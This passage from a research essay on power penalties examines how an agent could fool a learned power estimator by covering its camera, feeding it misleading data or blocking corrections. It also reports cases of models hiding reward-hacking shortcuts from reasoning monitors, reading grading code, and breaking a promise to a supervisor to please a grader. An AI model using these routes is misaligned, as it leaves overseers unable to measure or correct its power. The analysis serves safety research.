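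The evidence from world models is less direct. The planners that did worse than random actions in Singh's two-room experiment may have chosen plans that looked good only in the model, but the experiment didn't distinguish this from ordinary prediction error.

### Larger penalties and misplaced ones

Some failures come from gaps in the rules and would remain even if a scorer applied those rules perfectly. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings whose rules were either invented or based on real regulations. In 32 of them, they removed amendments that had closed historical loopholes. They then trained a language model to propose high-scoring strategies, without asking it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61% of those loopholes.

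In one setting, a traveler earned a point for every dollar saved on airfare and 50 points for arriving. The airline could punish travelers who broke its ticket rules by suspending their frequent-flyer accounts. The trained model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the layover. It also suggested taking only carry-on luggage, which made this plan possible, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking, which made the punishment harder to apply.

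Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the score by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed mostly flat. A plan that triggers no penalty is unaffected, because its penalty is still zero after multiplication. Raising λ in a power penalty would fail in the monitoring machine and locked steering cases for the same reason. It could even lead the agent to choose the loophole, since it would lower the scores of plans that don't use it.

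Regularization didn't help much either. In three high-stakes settings, the average share of loopholes found fell from 0.70 with no defense to 0.57 with the best one, which made the model's proposals less random. A KL penalty made only a marginal difference, although it had prevented the collapse with the mathematics judge, possibly because a brief, sensible-sounding travel plan is much closer to a language model's ordinary behavior than an answer stuffed with HTML tags. Loopholes in a power penalty could be of either type. In all three settings, a second language model scored written strategies, and no agent carried them out.

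The case closest in form to a power penalty comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.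 That comparison is the best reason to think the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

After Google penalized a sign of the problem, the sign became rarer while the problem probably grew. Measured power could likewise fall while real power rose. The analogy is limited because Google's penalty applied to text that the model wrote and could change directly. An AUP agent doesn't write its own Q-values, but it can choose plans that receive favorable ones, and in some designs it can also affect the estimator's training data.

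### A direct test

The 2019 gridworlds are small enough that a program can calculate the exact attainable utility of every auxiliary goal in every state, so researchers could test directly whether agents exploit errors in a power penalty. They could train the estimator as usual, stop updating it, and then train agents against it for different lengths of time. For each agent, they would compare the estimated penalty with the exact one, both for the agent's final plan and for random plans with similar rewards. If the selection effect matters, the estimates will be too low mainly for the agents' final plans, and the underestimate will grow with further training.

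A second group of agents should train against the exact penalties. If these agents still gain power without being penalized, the cause must be the formula itself. The levels would need movable parts or lockable controls, because an agent that can only walk and push crates has few ways to restrict itself.

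## When the agent affects how its power is estimated

An estimator that keeps learning gets its data from the agent, so the agent's behavior can create new errors or keep old ones from being corrected. This can't happen once the estimator stops learning, though any errors it already has remain.

An agent can influence the estimate in three ways. First, it chooses the experience that the estimator learns from. A robot that never tries a door, for example, gives the estimator no data about what lies behind it. Second, the agent can shape the observations or beliefs that the estimator takes as input, for example by covering a camera. Third, it can alter the estimator's parameters, the stored numbers that turn an input into a value estimate, by editing a file or persuading somebody to install an update.

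Much of this influence is accidental. For example, a robot may avoid a door because its task lies elsewhere. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. These conditions describe the agent's situation and don't determine whether a trained agent ever acts on the goal.

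### Data from the agent's own behavior

In the 2019 gridworlds, the agent acted randomly for the first 4,000 episodes. For the last 2,000, it took the action that looked best under the penalized reward 80% of the time. Most of the data used to train the auxiliary tables in those later episodes therefore came from the policy that the penalty was supposed to restrain.

With five actions, a random agent makes any particular move 20% of the time. In the last phase, the agent makes a move that looks unattractive only about 4% of the time. If it can discover an ability only by making four such moves at the start of an episode, it should discover the ability about six times in the random phase and about 0.005 times in the last phase. An ability missing from the tables at episode 4,000 will probably still be missing at the end.

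The penalty also affects what data the agent collects. If the tables overestimate how much an action changes the agent's power, the agent avoids the action and collects little evidence that the penalty is too high. If they underestimate the change, the agent takes the action more often, which should correct the error, but only if the agent then tries what the action makes possible. For example, if the action opens a workshop, the tables can't reflect the workshop's value for other goals until the agent tries the tools, and an agent busy with its task won't try them. Q-learning can learn about one goal while the agent pursues another, but only from actions the agent actually takes.

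The gridworld agent cannot plan any of this. Its Q-values depend on the state of the board, which doesn't include the tables, and an action gets no credit for reducing penalties in later episodes. In SafeLife, the auxiliary network had stopped learning before the penalized agent began. An agent that works for months and knows that the estimator will be retrained on its logs could plan such behavior. If it leaves a powerful tool alone or uses it badly while the logs are being recorded, its later penalties for picking up that tool will be smaller.

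### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of which variables can affect which others in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causes. Dotted arrows lead into decisions and show what the agent knows when it decides. With a power estimator that keeps learning, one path through the diagram is

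action now → estimator's parameters later → penalty later → reward later

An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, as the parameters do here. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through another of the agent's own decisions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative. For example, an agent that uses a thermometer only to decide when to open a window gains nothing by making the thermometer read falsely.

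A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

### Judging plans by the current estimator

Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. Two other squares each hold the reward for one kind of object, and stepping on a square switches its value between −1 and +1. A standard agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will observe, sets both values to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

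One remedy is to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current reward function, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. Switching to a more generous function later then has no value in itself. But the agent's later decisions will still follow whatever function is in place by then, and its behavior depends on whether it takes this into account. If it does, it predicts that a correction would make it stop gathering rocks, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current function would govern all its later decisions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the reward squares. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

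Designers could treat a power estimator the same way. Suppose an agent has ten time slots and can do one job in each, earning a task reward of 1 per job. The correct penalty is 1.5 per job, so the agent should do nothing. In the first scenario, the estimator is correct, but the agent can spend the first slot giving it misleading records, after which it will output a penalty of 0.2. In the second, the estimator already outputs 0.2, and engineers will correct it after the first slot unless the agent spends that slot hiding evidence of the error.

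| How the agent judges its plans | Gain from spoiling a correct estimator | Gain from blocking a correction |
|---|---|---|
| By the penalties it will actually receive | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| By the current estimator, planning for later changes | −4.5 | 6.4 |
| By the current estimator, ignoring later changes | 0 | −0.8 |

After spoiling the estimator, the standard agent can do nine jobs that each score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, for a total of 7.2. The current estimator scores the same nine jobs at −0.5 each, so an agent that judges by it and foresees doing them expects to lose 4.5 and leaves a good estimator alone. But the same agent also protects a bad estimator, because blocking the correction means giving up one job worth 0.8 to keep nine. Only the agent that ignores later changes has no reason to interfere in either scenario.

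Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some variants of SARSA may plan for them. This is mildly reassuring for the AUP gridworlds, where the agents used Q-learning.

### Where the assumptions fail

These results depend on assumptions that suit a hand-written reward function better than a learned estimate of power.

The reward function has to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if operators monitor the agent's measured power and relax their supervision when the measurement is low. A low measurement is then useful to the agent no matter how it evaluates its plans.

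The result for agents that plan for later changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. An estimator made of learned Q-values contains little else, because the values were learned from what followed each action. Such an agent may therefore have a reason to influence the estimator in order to gain information, as well as to preserve the estimator. The result for agents that ignore later changes doesn't need this assumption.

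Finally, the reward for a future situation must depend only on that situation, not on the reward function in place at the time. Full-information power can meet this condition. But the agent's realized power tomorrow depends on what it will have learned by then, and it may store part of that knowledge in the same Q-values that make up the estimator. Measuring tomorrow's power with today's estimator removes one reason to tamper, but misses power that the agent gains by learning, as when the credential became useful once the manual arrived.

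Isolating or encrypting the reward process is an alternative, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### False observations and false beliefs

An estimator that nobody can alter may still receive false inputs. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds level, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can step on a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

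To escape a power penalty, an agent would have to make acting and doing nothing look the same to the estimator. Suppose covering the camera incurs a one-time penalty of 5 under the stepwise baseline, and picking up each of ten keys would normally incur a penalty of 3.1. If the estimator can't detect the keys while the camera is covered, an agent that covers it first incurs a total penalty of 5 instead of 31.

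The agent may avoid tampering with observations that it needs itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function share their observations. If the agent and the power estimator have separate cameras, the agent can block the estimator's camera and still see.

Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can remember doing so and still believe that the goal area is empty. The agent already computes expected power from its beliefs, but the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One version of a world model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, switching versions reverses the behavior it rewards.

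An agent that plans for changes to its world model may have a reason to preserve the current model, even if a better one would represent more of its power. An agent that ignores such changes has no such reason, as long as the world model is private and the reward function stays fixed. The second condition is hard to meet for a power estimator, because one fixed program would have to interpret every later version of the model.

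The agent's beliefs also contain only what it can infer from its actions and observations. For an ordinary task, the designers can withhold the reward until the agent has clearly finished, which gives it a reason to produce evidence that it has. A power penalty creates the opposite motive, because an agent that has gained power is penalized less if no evidence of that power appears.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

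*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor gives 1 under the doctor's. The averages in the table follow from these numbers.

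| What the child believes about the parents | Average reward after asking the mother | Average reward after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

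A learning process is riggable if the agent's choices change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the result depends on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. For example, when the parents answer independently, choosing which one to ask doesn't shift the average. But if they disagree, that choice settles the child's career, so no fact about the world determines which career is right.

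Rigging can lead an agent to waste reward knowingly. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 0.5, whichever career follows. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because it then gets a reward of 9.5 rather than 1.

An agent can still exploit an unriggable learning process. In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions. The probability that it is assigned the reward function for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so swapping doesn't count as rigging. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

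Value learning is uninfluenceable in the limit if the conditions for convergence hold, including unlimited exploration. The Q-values then depend only on the environment and the auxiliary goal, regardless of which policy collected the data.

With finite data, the agent's choices affect the estimate of its power. Suppose an auxiliary goal is impossible without a certain tool, and the tool has an even chance of raising the agent's attainable value for that goal to 0.9 or being useless. A value table that starts at zero will give the tool no value until the agent tests it. The average estimate is 0.45 if the agent runs a conclusive test and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent can rig the estimate by not testing the tool.

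An estimator that started with a well-calibrated estimate of 0.45 and updated it correctly would not have this flaw, because testing would not change its estimate on average. Even so, the AUP penalty can be lower when the agent knows less. Suppose attainable utility is now 0.5, and using another tool will either raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, with equal probability. Before any test, the expected value after using the tool is 0.5, the same as after doing nothing, so the measured change is zero. After a harmless test, the measured change from using the tool is 0.4, whatever the test showed. An agent that intends to use the tool anyway therefore gets a smaller penalty if it doesn't test it first.

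### Counterfactual learning and decoupled feedback

Armstrong and colleagues present a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy. Suppose the designers choose "ask the father" as that policy. If the father would say doctor, the doctor's reward function applies even if the child asks the mother, so the child gains nothing by asking her. When the parents' answers are independent, the child should ask the father, because only his answer shows what he would have said.

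For AUP, the fixed policy could be to act at random. The first 4,000 gridworld episodes already supply such data, so designers could leave the last 2,000 episodes out of the auxiliary tables. In a large world, however, random behavior reaches few places, so the agent would have to estimate what it would have learned from longer exploration. Nayebi's results imply that even a perfect world model wouldn't fully determine this.

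A counterfactual agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose engineers repair the estimator after the agent finds a credential. If the agent would not have found the credential under the fixed policy, the engineers would not have made the repair, so the agent keeps using the old estimates.

Decoupled feedback, which Everitt and colleagues describe as feedback on hypotheticals, separates the action that an evaluator scores from the action that the agent takes. Suppose that work deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but every score rises by 5 while the agent tampers. An evaluator that always scores the agent's current action gives work 1 and tampering 5. If the evaluator instead scores a randomly chosen action, independently of what the agent is doing, and the agent tampers half the time, both scores rise by 2.5 on average. Work then averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, so training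 favors work.

This protection works only if tampering has the same effect on every score. If tampering raises only its own score, that score averages 2.5 while the score for work stays at 1.

Decoupling protects a power penalty less because the no-op's penalty is always zero. Suppose tampering lowers the estimated penalty for every other action by 1. The agent still ranks those actions correctly, but an action with a reward of 1 and a real penalty of 1.5 now scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, so the agent takes it when it should do nothing.

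### Do trained agents acquire these incentives?

The arguments so far concern agents that maximize a formula. Turner later objected that reward reinforces behavior and need not become a trained agent's goal, which also applies here. If an agent has never tampered, training can't have reinforced tampering, however much reward it would bring. On this view, a path in a causal diagram matters only if the agent comes across it during training or starts to think about reward for some other reason.

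Some agents do learn to tamper. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which PPO agents were rewarded for keeping simulated internal needs satisfied and had an easy action that reset those needs. They learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task, although solving it was optimal under that reward. So showing that an ideal agent wouldn't tamper doesn't rule out that a trained one will.

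The paper then tested rewards that a computer search had selected using environments without the reset. When the researchers added a free reset and retrained agents on one of these rewards, the search had given no protection. A power estimator tuned in a simulator where tampering is impossible could fail similarly in a workplace where the agent can tamper.

Tampering can also spread without any intention behind it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it gives the effect of one round of training on the average level of a trait:

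change in average trait = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

The weight is the factor by which training makes a response more or less common, before rescaling. Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts happen to spoil the estimator's data, and these have a weight of 1.2 while all others have a weight of 1. The share of attempts that spoil the data rises to 5.9% after one round and to about 67% after twenty. A trait can spread this way without causing the higher reward, as long as the two occur together. In language models that Soubki and colleagues trained, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured changes in traits.

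Whether a behavior spreads depends partly on when it lowers the power penalty. If spoiled data lower the penalties only in later episodes, the attempts that spoiled the data gain no extra weight, so the behavior doesn't spread in this way. Covering a camera is more likely to spread because it lowers the penalty immediately.

An agent that reasons about its own reward could tamper even if it has never done so before. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes such reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. A simulated boat that scores points by spinning in circles is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A coding model that avoids altering a test only because it expects a grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

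Behavior alone often can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behavior and that another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how the copies behave shows which party the model follows.

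The researchers applied this to OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the documents said the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

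The fuller account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds results from 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, though the size of the trend varied between tests. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed relatively little. In some other tests, the model searched for its grader or read the grading code in up to a third of samples.

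These findings are consistent with Turner's point. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they measure how far a given model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. But the results show that Turner's point doesn't guarantee safety in general, because at the late stage the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

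However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of training.

Nobody seems to have tried this method on a power penalty. Researchers could teach one copy of an agent that the estimator counts new passwords but not scheduled scripts, and teach another copy the reverse. If each copy preferred to keep access by whichever means it believed the estimator would miss, the agent would be trying to lower its measured power rather than its actual power.

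To explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't, researchers need to know which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

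A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent starts out 10,000 times as likely to rely on a habit suited to one environment as to reason about its grader. Both work equally well, and each training update there makes both 10% more likely relative to everything else. After 100 updates in that environment, the ratio is unchanged. If the updates are instead spread over 100 environments, each with a different habit, each habit is strengthened once, while reasoning about the grader is strengthened 100 times. Reasoning about the grader then gains on each habit by a factor of 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500, which is enough to overtake them all.

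An AUP agent that trains on a single game board gains little extra from a general understanding of how its power is measured. But a language-model agent might train in thousands of environments that all use the same estimator, so learning what that estimator misses could help it in every one.

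## Cautious estimates under uncertainty

Designers who can't remove the errors from a power estimate can still choose which way it errs. Underestimating a task reward is safer than overestimating it, because the agent then misses some real opportunities instead of pursuing imaginary ones. Gains in power are safer to overestimate, because the agent then avoids some harmless actions instead of acquiring abilities that the penalty doesn't cover. Researchers developed most of the available methods for task rewards, so these methods tend to underestimate, which is the wrong direction for a power penalty.

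### The direction of caution

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded data, and many of its methods lower the estimated value of actions that the data doesn't cover. Recent work on language models similarly lowers uncertain reward estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble of models or a set of simulated annotators disagrees about it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward that any model in an ensemble assigns.

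Auxiliary Q-values learned this way would hide gains in power. Suppose doing nothing is familiar and has a value of 100, and the method subtracts 30 from the value of any unfamiliar action.

| Unfamiliar action | Real value | Real change | Lowered value | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the off-switch | 130 | +30 | 100 | **0** |
| Breaking a machine | 70 | −30 | 40 | **−60** |

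The lowered values double the penalty for breaking the machine and remove the penalty for disabling the off-switch. Raising unfamiliar values by 30 would have the opposite effect. The caution therefore has to apply to the change. If L and U are lower and upper bounds on a Q-value, a cautious penalty uses

largest possible change = the larger of U(a) − L(∅) and U(∅) − L(a)

where the first difference covers gains and the second covers losses.

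### Lower and upper bounds on empowerment

Penalties based on empowerment have the same problem, because the usual estimators give lower bounds. They train a second network to guess, from the later sensor reading S′, which action A the agent took. If q(A | S′) is the probability that this network gives to the action actually taken, then

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | S′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, before anyone sees its result. For example, an agent that can walk into any of four rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the guessing network can only tell the two left rooms from the two right ones, the estimate is 1 bit. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) notes that the bound is tight if the network is expressive enough and learns well. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes an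 alternative that predicts results from actions instead, but this also gives a lower bound.

A lower bound works well for agents that seek empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compared lower-bound estimates with exact values in environments of at most 400 states. In a two-room environment, the correlation was 1.00, although the estimates explained only 90% of the variation in the exact values. An agent looking for the most empowered position needs only the right ranking, but a penalty also depends on the size of the differences. To avoid underestimating a gain in empowerment, the penalty must use an upper bound for empowerment after the action and a lower bound for empowerment after doing nothing.

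Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, derived an upper bound for methods that try to minimize information:

I(A; S′) ≤ average of log₂ P(S′ | A) over real pairs − the same average over shuffled pairs

A shuffled pair combines an action with the result of an unrelated trial. The bound applies to one way of choosing actions, so designers would need its maximum over all such ways.

Another upper bound comes from information security, where maximal leakage measures how much a system could reveal to an eavesdropper:

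empowerment ≤ log₂ (sum over s of the largest P(s | a) for any action a)

Heitzig and Potham (2025) prove this for a single decision in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which proposes AI systems that increase human power. Let Z be the sum, and let q be the distribution that gives each outcome s the probability (largest P(s | a))/Z. The information that actions carry about outcomes can't exceed the average of log₂ (P(s | a)/q(s)), and the ratio inside the logarithm is never above Z.

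Suppose an agent has two switches, and each usually lights its own lamp but sometimes lights the other lamp. The table gives the empowerment and both bounds in bits when the agent uses each switch half the time.

| Chance of lighting the matching lamp | Empowerment | CLUB | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.029 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
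| 99% | 0.92 | 3.25 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

CLUB is close to the true value when the switches barely work, but becomes useless when they work reliably. Maximal leakage is exact for perfect switches, but about a hundred times too high for ones that barely work. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that the ratio of maximal leakage to the true value has no upper limit. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) leaves open whether the measure is too conservative in practice.

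Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar result for decisions over several steps. Designers could treat every sequence of actions as a single action, but with five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences.

Both upper bounds also require the true probabilities P(s | a). If a learned model predicts the same results whatever the agent does, both formulas give zero, even if the agent's actions do affect the results. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is no longer guaranteed to hold when a network supplies the probabilities. It still holds if the network's predictions fit the real pairs of actions and results at least as well as they fit shuffled pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) nevertheless treats the learned version as an upper bound for any network, but a model that ignores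 actions is a counterexample.

### Differences within an ensemble

One way to allow for a wrong model is to use several. An ensemble is a group of estimators that designers train separately, for example on different samples of the data. Disagreement between its members is a sign of uncertainty. Suppose that three members estimate the same two Q-values for one auxiliary goal:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
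|---|---|---|---|
| Q(a) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Q(∅) | 4.9 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the program subtracts Q(∅) from Q(a) within each ensemble member and then takes the largest result, the change is 0.2. If it bounds the two values separately, it subtracts the lowest Q(∅) from the highest Q(a) and gets 9 − 4.9 = 4.1. With λ = 0.1, the penalties for ten such actions would total 0.2 by the first method and 4.1 by the second. A rule that adds two standard deviations to the mean gives a change of about 0.25 from the differences and 8.1 from separate bounds.

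Subtracting within each member is justified if the member's errors affect both values alike. Here the members' estimates of how well the agent can do vary widely, but their estimates of the difference the action makes are all small. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows the same for panels of AI judges that choose the best of several answers. An error that shifts the scores of all answers to a question equally doesn't change which answer wins.

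Separate bounds are appropriate when the pairing carries no information, for example if Q(a) and Q(∅) come from different networks trained on different data. They are also safer if the designers suspect that each network gives similar values to all actions only because it smooths over local differences, since all three differences between Q(a) and Q(∅) could then be small and wrong.

The program should also take the absolute value of each member's predicted change before combining them. If half of the members expect a new tool to raise attainable utility by 0.4 and the other half expect it to lower it by 0.4, the average change is zero, even though every member predicts a change of magnitude 0.4. Taking absolute values first means the agent no longer gets a smaller penalty by leaving the tool untested.

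With many auxiliary goals, the program should compute the whole penalty for each ensemble member before choosing the highest. If one member predicts changes of 1 and 0 for two goals, and another predicts 0 and 1, each gives an average of 0.5. Taking the highest change for each goal separately gives an average of 1, which neither member predicts.

### How much caution to add

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the common rules for combining an ensemble's rewards. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed rewards with worse ones, but pays a cost that grows with the distance from the original beliefs. For an uncertain penalty P, with λ already included, their formula becomes

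cautious penalty = τ · log(average of e^(P/τ))

The logarithm is natural, and a smaller τ makes the adversary stronger. The result approaches the ordinary mean as τ grows, and the highest estimate in the ensemble as τ approaches zero. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the result equals the mean plus the variance divided by 2τ.

In one of their illustrations, eight of ten members give a suspicious response a high reward and two don't. The equivalent for a power penalty would be eight estimates of 0 and two of 1.

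| τ | Full formula | Mean plus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.98 |

At low values of τ, the variance rule gives a penalty higher than any member's estimate, because it assumes a bell curve that these estimates don't follow. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, where more complicated corrections are even harder to estimate. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members.

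The mean is adequate when uncertainty matters little, and the variance rule suits errors that are roughly symmetric. The highest estimate is better when an estimator may be badly wrong in a few cases, as with a credential that most ensemble members treat as meaningless text. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), using the worst case protects a reward if at least one member doesn't overestimate it. For a penalty, at least one member must not underestimate it for each plan the agent might choose.

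In language-model training, Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty. AUP has no KL penalty, so its designers would have to choose τ as well as λ.

### Evidence from judges and reward models

No published experiment appears to have tested a cautious ensemble on a power penalty. The closest recent evidence comes from Afrin and Shihab, who had a small language model attempt grade-school mathematics problems 32 times each. Judges then picked one attempt per problem. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 44 of the 120 test problems.

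| How the five judges' scores were combined | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a deduction for disagreement | 13 |

The differences between the rules are too small to be meaningful. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the individual judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also clearly reduced how far the chosen answers' scores overstated their quality, but the overstatement was larger with the cautious rules than with the plain mean. The test covered only one task and one weak model, which got 3% of its attempts right.

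Avoiding regions where a score is unreliable may help more than estimating its uncertainty. Gradient regularization does this without an ensemble. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the smaller model trained against a judge reached 41.0% accuracy with gradient regularization and 20.7% without regularization.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If none of them represents what a credential does, each predicts that copying it won't change the agent's power. The mean, the spread and the highest estimate of that change are then all zero.

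Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J judges whose errors are independent apart from the shared part:

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Suppose two ensembles have five members each. In the first, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, so the error variance is 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. In the second, Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, so the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The first ensemble has about five times the error variance of the second but a tenth of the disagreement. An agent that searches for plans with low penalties can exploit the shared error, c, no matter how many members the designers add.

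Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all judges overrate an answer by 2, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give an answer that really is better by 2. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or an additional assumption.

Real judges share much of their error. In one test, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would have. This cut the typical error by 18%, compared with 50% for four independent judges. If additional judges had the same average correlation, averaging even an unlimited number would reduce the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

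Ensemble members that have different architectures and are trained on different data should share fewer mistakes. Training several Q-networks on one shared encoder saves computation, but if the encoder omits keys, every member will omit them too.

Guarantees based on outside measurements can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used two separate measures of quality to derive a bound on how far search could inflate a score. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while their typical estimate of the variance they were trying to bound was 0.017. The bound was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that sufficient precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

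### Paralysis and lost exploration

Extra caution raises the penalty for acting but not for doing nothing, because every ensemble member gives the no-op a penalty of zero. Suppose a task earns a reward of 1 after ten steps, with λ = 0.1, and at each step the ensemble predicts an average change of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the penalty uses the mean, it totals 0.3 and the task is worth doing. Adding two standard deviations raises the total to 1.1, so the agent does better by doing nothing.

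The problem is worst in unfamiliar places, where the members' predictions differ most. If a warehouse's layout changes overnight, the penalties may be too high for a robot to take any useful action. And if the robot never opens a harmless door because the predictions of what is behind it differ, they will continue to differ because the robot never sees what is there.

Designers could give the agent a bonus for exploring, but this would also encourage it to test dangerous tools. A person could open the door instead, or the designers could let the agent explore in a simulator. Both methods provide data without giving the agent a reason to acquire power at work.

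### Bayesian pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make help from a mentor part of the agent's design. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. The agent works as follows:

1. It assigns a probability to each of many possible world models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world.
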